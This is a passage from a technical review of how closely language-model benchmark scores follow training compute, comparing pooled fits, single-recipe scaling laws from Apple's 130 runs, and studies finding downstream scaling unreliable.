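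Ruan and colleagues don't report a separate R² for each benchmark against compute, but it can be calculated for these three from their table of scores. The first row below uses only the largest model from each of 14 families that don't specialise in code, so that families with many models don't dominate the result. These models' training compute ranges from 2.2 × 10²² to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The other rows use slightly different sets of models.

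| Pool | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 families | R² 0.57, error 13.5 points | R² 0.65, error 6.2 points | R² 0.78, error 3.6 points |
| The same, plus CodeLlama and StarCoder | R² 0.57, error 13.1 points | R² 0.54, error 8.0 points | R² 0.46, error 7.9 points |
| The first 14, without Phi and BLOOM | R² 0.84, error 8.5 points | R² 0.92, error 3.2 points | R² 0.85, error 3.2 points |

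HellaSwag has the highest R² in the first of the three pools, MMLU in the second and ARC-Challenge in the third. Any ranking of these benchmarks by pooled R² therefore depends heavily on a few unusual models.

StarCoder, which was trained mainly on code, causes most of the drop on HellaSwag. It scored 47%, about 29 points below the line through the 14 other models. On MMLU, Phi-2 is 27 points above the line and BLOOM is 27 points below it, and together they contribute more than half of the sum of squared residuals.

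The size of the errors is more consistent, with MMLU having the largest typical error in all three pools. This is partly because its scores rise about twice as steeply as those on the other two benchmarks. A straight line also fits MMLU less well, since several of the older models score close to the 25% floor. A bend in the curve doesn't lower the rank correlation, but MMLU's is still somewhat weaker in the first pool, at 0.84 compared with 0.92 for ARC-Challenge and 0.93 for HellaSwag.

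More training compute can even go with lower scores, as it did for CodeLlama. Meta made the 70-billion-parameter version by training Llama 2 70B further, mostly on code, which raised its total compute by about half, from 8.4 × 10²³ to 1.27 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its score fell from 70% to 60% on MMLU, from 67% to 57% on ARC-Challenge, and from 87% to 78% on HellaSwag. The extra training mainly improved its programming, which those three benchmarks don't test. Its score on the coding benchmark HumanEval rose from 30% to 55%.

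The scatter on MMLU almost disappears within the Qwen1.5 family, which has seven models in the table, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Straight lines fitted to their scores have an R² of 0.99 for MMLU, 0.98 for ARC-Challenge and 0.95 for HellaSwag, which is lower because its scores level off among the larger models. This is only one family, and its models were trained on different amounts of text, between 2.4 and 4 trillion tokens. Even so, the result suggests that MMLU scores scatter across developers because developers train their models differently, not because the scores are inherently erratic.

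### GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard

Ruan and colleagues tested how well compute predicts the GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard scores of larger models. They fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and used the curves to predict the scores of 30 larger ones. They then made the same predictions from the first three principal components. Predicting the scores of larger models is a harder test than R² because the curve has to hold outside the range used to fit it.

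Ruan and colleagues tested each model on GSM8K in three ways. They had it see some examples and then answer without writing out its reasoning, write out its reasoning first, or write five solutions whose answers were then combined. In every case, compute predicted scores less reliably than the principal components did. GSM8K was not among the benchmarks used to calculate the components, so they couldn't simply reproduce the scores they were meant to predict.

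Compute predicted scores better on BIG-Bench Hard. The predictions were reasonable whether or not the models wrote out their reasoning, though they did not capture the unusually high scores of the Phi models. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks may cancel out some of the noise. If so, the closer fit reflects how the benchmark is built as well as what it tests.

The principal components again predicted larger models' scores better than compute did on GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, as run on a newer public leaderboard.

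Researchers can estimate compute before training a model, but they can calculate the components only after testing the finished model on other benchmarks. The components therefore already reflect the quality of the model's data and training. Their advantage over compute indicates how much these factors matter across families, but it doesn't provide a pooled R² for GSM8K or BIG-Bench Hard to compare with the MMLU figures.

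### Rank correlations in chat and base models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks presented as tests of AI safety mostly measure general capability. They tested 26 chat models and had compute estimates for 21. The rank correlation between score and compute was 0.77 for GPQA, 0.83 for TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions), and 0.92 for QuALITY (a set of questions about long passages).

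With 21 models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The correlation is higher than the 0.64 for Epoch AI's ten models, but these 21 models also span a much wider range of training compute, down to Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, whose base model used about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Ren and colleagues also tested MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. They calculated a capability score, again the first principal component, from these and six other benchmarks, and reported each benchmark's correlation with that score rather than with compute. Among base models, the rank correlation between the capability score and compute was 0.965.

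Those two correlations limit what the third can be. If a benchmark correlates with the capability score at r₁, and the capability score correlates with compute at r₂, then the benchmark's correlation with compute must lie within this range:

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

For MMLU, r₁ is 0.931 and r₂ is 0.965, which gives 0.90 ± 0.10. The same calculation for the other benchmarks gives:

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability score, base models | Same, chat models | Possible correlation with compute, base models |
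|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| HellaSwag | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| MMLU | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| GSM8K | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| MATH | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.94 |

The ranges are approximate because the 0.965 figure covers only the base models with known compute. Each benchmark also contributes to the capability score, which raises its correlation with that score.

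The three reasoning benchmarks rank lowest, which fits the common explanation fairly well. But all six ranges overlap, so the actual order of the correlations with compute could be different. MATH stands out more clearly among chat models, where its correlation with the capability score is 0.23 lower than among base models, the largest drop of the twelve benchmarks. The correlation for GSM8K, which also tests mathematics, drops by only 0.06.

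*Safetywashing* reports a rank correlation of 0.965 between compute and capability, while Ruan and colleagues found that model families differ greatly in how much capability they get from the same compute. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. The base models in *Safetywashing* are mostly general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024, and include many sizes of the same families. Ruan and colleagues also included code models and older families such as BLOOM, OPT and Pythia. The wide range of compute among the *Safetywashing* models also helps keep the correlation high.

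### Separating model size, training text and family

A pooled fit to compute treats a large model trained on little text the same as a small model trained on a lot. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and trained on 0.37 trillion tokens, while Qwen1.5-14B has 14 billion parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens, yet the 6ND formula gives almost the same compute for both.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, fitted a model that keeps the two quantities apart. They used 12 benchmarks and 30 families, and assumed that a few underlying skills determine the scores. Each skill depends on the number of parameters N, the number of tokens D and the model's family:

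skill = α + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N × log D)

The term α differs between families and represents how efficiently each one turns resources into skill. It includes the effects of everything specific to the family, such as data quality and post-training. The β terms are the same for all families. A curve based on compute alone is the special case in which β₁ equals β₂ and β₃ is zero. Each benchmark score is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the skills.

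Maia Polo and colleagues took one family at a time, kept only its smallest model in the fitting data and predicted the scores of its larger ones. They compared versions that gave each family its own α with versions that used one α for all families. If a shared α predicts equally well, knowing a model's family adds little once its parameter and token counts are known. On some benchmarks, a shared α predicted almost as well as separate ones, so one curve was adequate for all developers, but on others it was not.

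The three-skill version gives some indication of which benchmarks belong in each group. GSM8K, MATH, GPQA, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard depended strongly on a skill the researchers labeled "Reasoning". ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, a test of common-sense pronoun resolution, depended on one labeled "Knowledge". The third skill was instruction following. The knowledge skill varied much more with parameters and tokens than the other two, and Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that it may be more sensitive to compute and depend less on model family.

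This agrees with the smaller typical errors for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in Ruan and colleagues' data. It only partly supports the common explanation, however, because MMLU is in the reasoning group. The group names are also the researchers' own interpretation of the statistical pattern. HellaSwag requires little specialist knowledge, while much of MMLU covers law, medicine and history, so the groups might be better described as everyday or elementary questions and more advanced ones.

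The fitted formula also implies that the best use of a given amount of compute depends on the skill. With 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, it favours a model of 31 billion parameters trained on 0.18 trillion tokens for reasoning, and one of 0.37 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens for knowledge. Both token counts are at the limits that Maia Polo and colleagues set from their data, so the exact figures mean little. BLOOM has far more parameters than Qwen1.5-14B and was trained on fewer tokens, as the formula recommends for reasoning, yet it scored 39 points lower on MMLU. In the *Sloth* model, a large difference in α between the two families would have to account for this.

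### The pooled results together

None of these four studies reports a pooled R² for MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard on the same models, and none includes TriviaQA, the most direct test of recall. The closest evidence for MMLU-Pro is the analysis by Mertens and colleagues. Figures can be compared only within the same pool of models.

| Benchmark | Model pool | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
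| MMLU | Largest model from each of 14 families, Ruan and colleagues | R² of a straight line | 0.57 |
| ARC-Challenge | The same 14 models | R² of a straight line | 0.65 |
| HellaSwag | The same 14 models | R² of a straight line | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond | Ten chat models, Epoch AI | R² of a straight line | 0.45 |
| MATH Level 5 | The same ten models | R² of a straight line | 0.31 |
| GPQA | 21 chat models, Ren and colleagues | Rank correlation with compute | 0.77 |
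| GSM8K | 77 base models, Ruan and colleagues | Prediction of larger models' scores | Compute less reliable than principal components |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 77 base models, Ruan and colleagues | Prediction of larger models' scores | Compute reasonable, except for Phi |
| MMLU-Pro | 809 models, Mertens and colleagues | Share of variation credited to compute | 32% |
| TriviaQA | None | None | No pooled result |

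## The same comparison when one team trains every model

Most of the scatter on MMLU disappeared within the Qwen1.5 family, but that family has only seven models. A much larger experiment by a single team gives a better test and also covers recall and mathematics.

### 130 models from one recipe

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports twelve benchmark scores for models from 130 training runs at Apple. The models have between 40 million and 17.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 357 billion tokens. They share one network design and fixed rules for settings such as the learning rate. In the main runs, the training text is 75% general web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics.

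The largest model used 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, a little under half as much as Llama 2 7B and about a thousandth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. All of them are base models, so post-training doesn't affect the scores.

The twelve benchmarks include TriviaQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and GSM8K, but not MMLU, GPQA or BIG-Bench Hard. WebQuestions is a second test of recall, with short factual questions and no answer options. The others test school science (SciQ), everyday physics (PIQA), working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and programming (HumanEval and LBPP).

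For the main analysis, the team gave each model about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is close to the most efficient ratio for a fixed amount of compute. They then fitted this law to each benchmark:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the score as a fraction, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. As compute grows, A / C^α shrinks from a large value towards 0, and Q rises from near 0 towards 1.

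Each tenfold increase in compute divides −log Q by 10^α. On TriviaQA, α is about 0.207, so the divisor is 1.61. At 6 × 10²¹ FLOP the fitted curve gives −log Q = 1.04, which is a score of 35%. Ten times as much compute gives 1.04 / 1.61 = 0.65, or 52%. From 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve passes through 1%, 7%, 19%, 35%, 52%, 67% and 78%, although no model in the study was large enough to test the last three values. (The column headings in the published table of constants appear to be wrong. The values here take α as the negative logarithm of the column headed "A", which gives scores consistent with the reported errors.)

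The result is an S-shaped curve with two constants to fit, compared with up to four for the sigmoid. It is steepest 37% of the way from floor to ceiling, then approaches the ceiling slowly.

The law has a floor of zero, so scores on multiple-choice benchmarks need rescaling first:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

On ARC-Challenge, where the floor Q_random is 21.5%, a score of 50% becomes 28.5 / 78.5 = 36%. Krajewski and colleagues found the floors for most of the multiple-choice benchmarks by training ten tiny models with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP each and averaging their scores. The floor was 29% on ARC-Easy, above the 25% expected from guessing, but below 25% on ARC-Challenge. The ARC-Challenge floor is probably lower than chance because the benchmark leaves out questions that simple word association answers correctly, so a model that has learned little else does worse than guessing.

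### Scatter among the fitted models

The average R² was 0.986, which measures how well the law fits the runs used to estimate its constants, not how well it predicts new ones. The average appears to cover only ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag, because the prediction errors listed beside it match the average for those five. It is therefore not evidence about GSM8K or TriviaQA.

The fitted runs span more than three orders of magnitude of compute, which raises R², so the typical error is more informative. It averaged 1.1 points, compared with 3.6 points on HellaSwag and 6.2 on ARC-Challenge in the pool of 14 families from Ruan and colleagues. The two sets of models differ in size and the curves differ in shape, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the pooled scatter on these benchmarks comes from differences between developers.

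A close fit doesn't guarantee good predictions. A more flexible curve, which allows one bend in the trend, fit the same runs better than the simple law, with an average R² of 0.993. But its average error on larger models was 2.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the simple law.

### Errors on larger models

To test the law's predictions, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, leaving out scores less than 5 points above the floor. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the fitted ones. The relative error is the error as a percentage of the actual score. The last column comes from a version of the law that estimates the ceiling instead of fixing it at 100%.

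| Benchmark | Average error | Relative error | Average error with a fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.5 points | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 points | 1.3% | 0.7 points |
| Winogrande | 1.2 points | 1.6% | 1.2 points |
| PIQA | 1.5 points | 1.9% | 0.2 points |
| LBPP | 1.5 points | 13.4% | 0.7 points |
| WebQuestions | 1.7 points | 7.3% | 0.3 points |
| HumanEval | 1.7 points | 5.1% | 1.3 points |
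| ARC-Easy | 1.9 points | 2.4% | 1.4 points |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 points | 3.5% | 1.7 points |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 points | 6.2% | 2.9 points |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 points | 3.7% | 0.8 points |
| GSM8K | 5.6 points | 9.7% | 6.4 points |

GSM8K has the largest error in points, as the common explanation predicts. But if recall followed compute most closely, the two recall tests, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, would have some of the smallest errors, and they don't. The error on TriviaQA is almost four times that on ARC-Challenge, which requires some inference as well as recall. Both recall tests also have larger relative errors than HumanEval, a programming test. Low scores inflate relative errors, however, and LBPP has the largest mainly because even the biggest models solved few of its problems.

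Some of these errors arise because the scores follow a smooth curve that the original law doesn't match. When the ceiling is estimated instead of fixed at 100%, HellaSwag's comes out at about 91% and its error falls from 3.0 to 0.8 points. The error on WebQuestions also falls sharply, although Krajewski and colleagues consider its estimated ceiling of 51% unlikely to be correct. For TriviaQA and GSM8K, the estimated ceiling stays at 100% and the errors rise slightly because the fitting procedure is different, so differences of less than a point between benchmarks mean little.

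GSM8K still has the largest error whichever curve is used, at 8.1 points for the curve with a bend. TriviaQA is also consistently predicted poorly, with an error of 4.2 points. Sampling error on a test of GSM8K's length is only about 1.4 points, too small to explain the GSM8K result. But the held-out set contains only about ten models, three of them with identical settings, so a curve that bends the wrong way in one place could produce most of the average error.

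GSM8K's scores also had further to rise. The table below gives estimates of how much each score increases over the held-out range, calculated from the law's constants as fitted to all the runs.

| Benchmark | Curve at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | Curve at 3.8 × 10²² FLOP | Rise | Average error as a share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 46% | 56% | 10 points | 7% |
| TriviaQA | 35% | 49% | 14 points | 19% |
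| WebQuestions | 19% | 27% | 8 points | 21% |
| GSM8K | 39% | 62% | 23 points | 24% |
| HellaSwag | 77% | 85% | 8 points | 35% |

Measured this way, GSM8K is only slightly less predictable than the two recall tests. Its steeper curve would explain most of its larger error in points.

GSM8K also had less data to fit. According to the same constants, its scores passed 5% only at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so its usable runs covered little more than one order of magnitude of compute, compared with about three for HellaSwag. This disadvantage has nothing to do with reasoning. Differences in range can't explain TriviaQA's error, though, since TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge each had about two orders of magnitude.

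MMLU isn't in these tests, but Krajewski and colleagues measured how well the score on each subject predicts the overall MMLU score. R² was 0.99 for sociology and 0.97 for US foreign policy, but only 0.44 for college physics and 0.40 for college chemistry. It was even lower for two subjects that rely heavily on recall, at 0.24 for global facts and zero for professional law, so a division between recall and calculation doesn't fully explain the pattern. Models this small may still be guessing on the hardest subjects, which would explain the low values.

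### Changing the model size or the training text

Krajewski and colleagues also trained models with ratios from about 10 to 160 tokens per parameter and fitted a law with separate terms for parameters (N) and tokens (D):

−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

On held-out runs, which included every model with the highest ratio, the average error was 1.8 points.

With 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a developer could train 5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or 1.8 billion parameters on about 280 billion tokens. Under the fitted constants, the second choice lowers the predicted score from 29% to 19% on GSM8K, from 43% to 39% on ARC-Challenge, from 30% to 26% on TriviaQA, and from 73% to 69% on HellaSwag. In a plot against compute, these differences would appear as scatter, and GSM8K would have the most. Pooled plots contain an even wider range of token-to-parameter ratios, as BLOOM and Qwen1.5-14B illustrate.

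Changing the training text has a much larger effect. The team trained another set of models only on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, using 44 compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. They kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter and left the rest of the setup unchanged. Scores on the mathematics and programming benchmarks stayed near chance. Scores rose more than 10 points above chance on eight of the twelve benchmarks, and the law fitted all eight well.

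At the top of that range, the curve for the original mixture gives 39% on GSM8K, while the C4 models solved hardly any of the problems. No difference in compute within the experiment could have made up for the missing text. If developers use different amounts of mathematical text, their GSM8K scores will therefore scatter widely in a pooled plot, even if each developer's models follow a smooth curve.

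This supports half of the common explanation, that scores on multi-step mathematics depend heavily on training data. It doesn't show that factual recall depends on data any less, because C4 contains little material resembling GSM8K or HumanEval but plenty of ordinary facts. A fair test would also remove the pages that state the answers to TriviaQA questions, which would presumably lower TriviaQA scores too. The C4 models were small, and larger ones might have risen above chance in mathematics.

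### The 39% result

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined published results for 46 benchmark tasks and found predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. The tasks included HellaSwag, BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, and parts of BIG-Bench, the larger collection from which BIG-Bench Hard comes.

Their plots use validation loss instead of compute on the horizontal axis. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it didn't train on, and it falls as compute grows. An earlier version of the paper describes the 18 tasks as closely fitting linear scaling laws, meaning that the scores form a straight line after the loss is transformed. The researchers fitted a curve to each task but sorted the tasks by judging the overall pattern, using informal definitions.

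The last column below compares each pattern with the kind of curve that Krajewski and colleagues fitted.

| Category | Pattern as validation loss falls | Could a rising S-shaped curve describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Scores rise with little variation around the trend | Yes |
| Breakthrough | Scores stay flat, rise abruptly, then level off | Yes, if some models are above the floor |
| Noisy | Scores rise but vary greatly around the trend | Only the general direction |
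| Trendless | Scores are flat, or too noisy to show a trend | No |
| Nonmonotonic | Scores switch between rising and falling | No |
| Inverse | Scores fall | No |

Lourie and colleagues count breakthrough tasks as irregular because the rise can't be predicted from the flat part. The Apple team leaves out scores close to the floor and then fits an S-shaped curve, so the same tasks could count as predictable under its approach. The 39% would be higher if it included every task that follows a smooth S-shaped curve. It would still be well short of 100%, because better models score lower on some tasks, and no rising curve can describe those.

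### Which changes altered the trend

The relationship between validation loss and benchmark scores can depend on the text used to measure the loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection, followed the same HellaSwag curve. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared to score far better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, the same change reversed which training text appeared better. Plots against training compute don't have this problem, because a model's training compute doesn't depend on the validation text.

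The other comparison does matter for compute plots. Two research projects had tested their own models on ten of the same tasks, one with a program called LLM Foundry and the other with one called OLMES. The projects also differed in network design, prompts, the number of worked examples and sometimes the number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues highlight three tasks on which the trends differed, even among models trained on C4 in both projects:

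- On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the LLM Foundry results but followed a clean curve in the OLMES results. The LLM Foundry version had fewer answer options.
- On MMLU, scores rose in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.
- On BoolQ, the OLMES results showed no trend. The models' validation losses were too similar, and a trend appeared more clearly in the LLM Foundry results, which covered a wider range.

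The BoolQ result is another case of a narrow range of compute distorting R². The CommonsenseQA and MMLU results are more worrying for comparisons between benchmarks, because they suggest that how closely a benchmark's scores appear to follow compute can depend on how a team builds and tests its models, even when the training text is nominally the same. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which one was responsible.

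### How far the two studies disagree

The studies agree on more than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues claim that scores are predictable when the data mixture and method are fixed and models have enough compute to score clearly above chance. They think scores on composite tasks, such as those in BIG-Bench, may rise in steps or even fall for a while. Lourie and colleagues accept that predictable trends often exist, but argue that researchers must check for one in each new setting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) likewise limits the direct law to a single recipe and to tasks on which models score above chance.

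The choice of tasks probably explains much of the remaining difference. The Apple team chose twelve popular benchmarks, and its models eventually rose above chance on all of them. The 46 tasks are a broader sample, and some may have been too hard for the models tested or too small to give stable scores. Neither sample represents benchmarks in general, so we can't use 39% or twelve out of twelve to estimate how often scores follow compute.

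Researchers still disagree about whether one simple formula is enough. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), from New York University, covers 66 tasks and finds that as models grow, scores rise steadily on some tasks but level off or fall on others. S-shaped logistic curves missed the actual scores by 3.56 points on average, while a neural network that learned from each model's earlier scores and detailed validation losses missed by 1.99 points. The improvement suggests that part of what looks like noise around a simple curve is a regular pattern that the curve can't represent.

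## Slopes and the compute between floor and ceiling

Two benchmarks can follow compute equally closely even if scores on one rise from guessing to near the ceiling when compute grows a few thousandfold, and scores on the other need it to grow a few millionfold. Slope and span both measure this difference, and either can be calculated from the other given the floor and the ceiling.

### Converting a slope into a span

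A score on the sigmoid is 10% of the way from floor to ceiling when exp(−b(log₁₀ C − m)) equals 9, and 90% of the way when it equals 1/9. These points lie ln 9 / b below and above the midpoint, so:

span = 2 ln 9 / b = 4.39 / b

The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where its slope is (c − f)b/4. Substituting for b gives the span in terms of the slope:

span = 1.10 × (c − f) / steepest slope

A straight line with the same slope would cover the middle 80% over a span of 0.80 × (c − f) / slope. The sigmoid's span is 37% wider because the curve flattens towards both ends.

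For the law −log Q = A / C^α, the left-hand side is 2.30 at a score of 10% and 0.105 at 90%, which is 21.9 times smaller. Each tenfold increase in compute divides it by 10^α, so the number of tenfold increases needed is log₁₀(21.9) / α:

span = 1.34 / α

The steepest slope of this curve is 0.85 × α(c − f). Substituting for α gives almost the same formula as before, with 1.13 in place of 1.10, so the choice of curve hardly affects the conversion. But the climb from 10% to 50% takes half of the span on the sigmoid and 39% on this curve.

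### GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5

Epoch AI's pooled slopes for these two benchmarks convert as follows, taking 100% as the ceiling:

| | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 25% | 0% |
| Average slope per tenfold increase in compute | 12 points | 17 points |
| Same slope with guessing rescaled to 0 | 16 points | 17 points |
| Span, upper estimate | 6.9 orders of magnitude | 6.5 orders of magnitude |

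Most of the apparent difference in slope comes from the benchmarks' different floors. GPQA Diamond scores can rise only 75 points above the floor, so 12 points is 16% of the range, almost the same share as on MATH Level 5.

The spans are upper estimates because an average slope can't exceed the steepest slope. The illustrative GPQA Diamond curve rises by an average of 13 points per tenfold increase in compute between 10²⁴ FLOP and the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. At its midpoint, the curve's slope is 21 points per tenfold increase. Its span is 4.39 / 1.2 = 3.7 orders of magnitude, little more than half the upper estimate of 6.9.

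These figures come from a pool in which newer models tend to have both more compute and better training. If developers increased compute alone, scores would probably rise more slowly and the spans would be longer. The spans also depend on which models are included. The ten models with scores on both tests had slopes of 7 points on GPQA Diamond and 11 on MATH Level 5, which would give spans of about 12 and 10 orders of magnitude. The difference between 6.9 and 6.5 therefore means very little.

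### Spans under a single training recipe

The Apple experiment gives cleaner estimates because one team trained every model in the same way. The table uses the constants that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to all their runs with about 20 tokens per parameter. The last two columns give the compute at which the curve is 10% and 90% of the way from floor to ceiling.

| Benchmark | α | Steepest slope per tenfold increase | Span (orders of magnitude) | 10% of the way (FLOP) | 90% of the way (FLOP) |
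|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.373 | 32 points | 3.6 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| HellaSwag | 0.287 | 18 points | 4.7 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10²³ |
| TriviaQA | 0.207 | 18 points | 6.5 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.186 | 12 points | 7.2 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| ARC-Easy | 0.184 | 11 points | 7.3 | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |

HellaSwag and TriviaQA scores rise by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in training compute. However, HellaSwag goes from floor to ceiling over almost two fewer orders of magnitude of compute, because a quarter of its scale lies below the guessing rate.

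GSM8K has by far the shortest span. Its scores rise from 10% to 90% with about 4,000 times as much compute, while the same rise on TriviaQA requires about 3 million times as much. This difference fits a division between multi-step reasoning and recall, but the programming tests don't. HumanEval has a span of 7.6 orders of magnitude and LBPP, a harder programming test, has a span of 9.7, both longer than TriviaQA's. WebQuestions, the other recall test, has the longest span at 10.4.

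The law with separate terms for parameters and tokens provides a check on these exponents. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, both grow with the square root of compute, so their exponents must be halved to compare them with α. The halved exponents are 0.41 and 0.33 for GSM8K, on either side of its α of 0.373, and 0.22 and 0.19 for TriviaQA, on either side of its α of 0.207.

Every figure in the last column is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiment used 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. At that compute, the HellaSwag curve is 81% of the way to the ceiling and the GSM8K curve 62%, but the TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge curves are still below halfway. Llama 2 70B, which was not in the experiment and used 22 times as much compute as its largest model, offers a rough test of the curves. It scored 67% on ARC-Challenge, where the curve gives 71%, and 87% on HellaSwag, where the curve gives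 94%. The miss is larger on HellaSwag, as one would expect if scores level off below 100%.

### Where scores leave the floor

A benchmark's starting point can be defined as the compute at which its scores are 10% of the way from floor to ceiling. Under the Apple recipe, ARC-Easy reaches this point with less than a hundredth of the compute required for GSM8K.

Another set of small models gives similar starting points for HellaSwag. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten types of model on eleven benchmarks, at five compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. One was an ordinary language model, which writes text from left to right, and the other nine were diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in a passage.

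The ordinary model's score on HellaSwag rose from 28.9% at the smallest budget to 40.1% at the largest. It passed 33%, which is 10% of the way from floor to ceiling, at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, twice the compute in the Apple fit. On ARC-Easy it rose from 35.1% to 42.9% and passed the equivalent point at about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly six times the Apple figure. A gap of this size isn't surprising, because the two teams used different training text and the Apple figure for ARC-Easy is near the bottom of the experiment's compute range.

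On two other benchmarks, these budgets were too small to produce a clear improvement. Averaged over the ten types, accuracy on Winogrande was still 50.8% at 10²⁰ FLOP, against 50% for guessing, and accuracy on BoolQ fell as compute increased. Scores on the other nine rose, but Wang and colleagues set aside COPA, a test of cause and effect, because it has only 100 questions, which gives each score a standard error of 4.8 points.

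The Winogrande result is consistent with the Apple fit, which reaches 55% only at about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The average is also lower than ordinary models would achieve, because the diffusion models needed 3 to 13 times as much compute to predict text equally well.

The amount of training compute at which MMLU scores rise above guessing depends heavily on the training recipe. OpenAI trained the GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, so the 13-billion-parameter model used about 2 × 10²² FLOP and the 175-billion-parameter model about 3 × 10²³. Only the larger model scored clearly above guessing, so the threshold for GPT-3 lies somewhere between those two amounts.

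Newer models rise above the floor with less compute. Krajewski and colleagues fitted no compute curve to MMLU, but they did try to predict overall MMLU scores from single subjects, and the results show how widely the overall scores must have varied. Professional law scores explained none of the variation (R² = 0), so the prediction's typical error, 9.8 points, equals the standard deviation of the overall scores. The range must be at least twice that, or 19.6 points. If the weakest models were guessing, which would score about 25%, the best scored about 45% or more, and none of the models used more than 3.8 × 10²² FLOP.

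Individual models differ even more. Phi-2 was well above the floor with a seventeenth of the compute that left BLOOM barely off it.

GSM8K's starting point also depends on the training text. It is 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a mixture containing 10% mathematics. The Apple models trained only on web pages still scored near zero at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so their starting point must be more than ten times higher, if they have one at all.

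Floors probably also help explain why Lourie and colleagues found that only 39% of tasks improved predictably. The models in the original experiments scored above chance on just 17 of the 46 tasks.

### How question difficulty shapes the curve

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so its curve depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose that a model's chance of answering a question follows a sigmoid with a floor of 0%, a ceiling of 100% and b = 2. Every question on one test has its midpoint at 10²³ FLOP, while on another test half the questions have their midpoint at 10²² FLOP and half at 10²⁴ FLOP.

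| Training compute (FLOP) | Uniform test | Easy half of mixed test | Hard half of mixed test | Whole mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2% | 12% | 0% | 6% |
| 10²² | 12% | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 10²⁴ | 88% | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 10²⁵ | 98% | 100% | 88% | 94% |

The uniform test spans 2.2 orders of magnitude of compute, and its score rises by up to 50 points per tenfold increase. The mixed test spans 3.4 orders of magnitude, and its score rises by at most 27 points, although each of its questions is as sensitive to compute as those on the uniform test. The rise is more gradual because small models already answer some of the easy half correctly and large models still miss some of the hard half.

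If the two halves were further apart, with midpoints at 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the score would rise to about 50% and then nearly level off. At 10²³ FLOP it would gain only 3.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, because models would have mastered the easy half but made little progress on the hard half. Such a mixture can produce the step-like curves that Krajewski and colleagues expect on composite benchmarks.

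In the extreme case, each question goes from always wrong to always right at its own threshold of compute. The benchmark curve then shows the share of questions whose threshold lies below each amount of compute, and the span is the range of thresholds for the middle 80% of questions. A long span could reflect a wide range of difficulty, even if no single question improves gradually.

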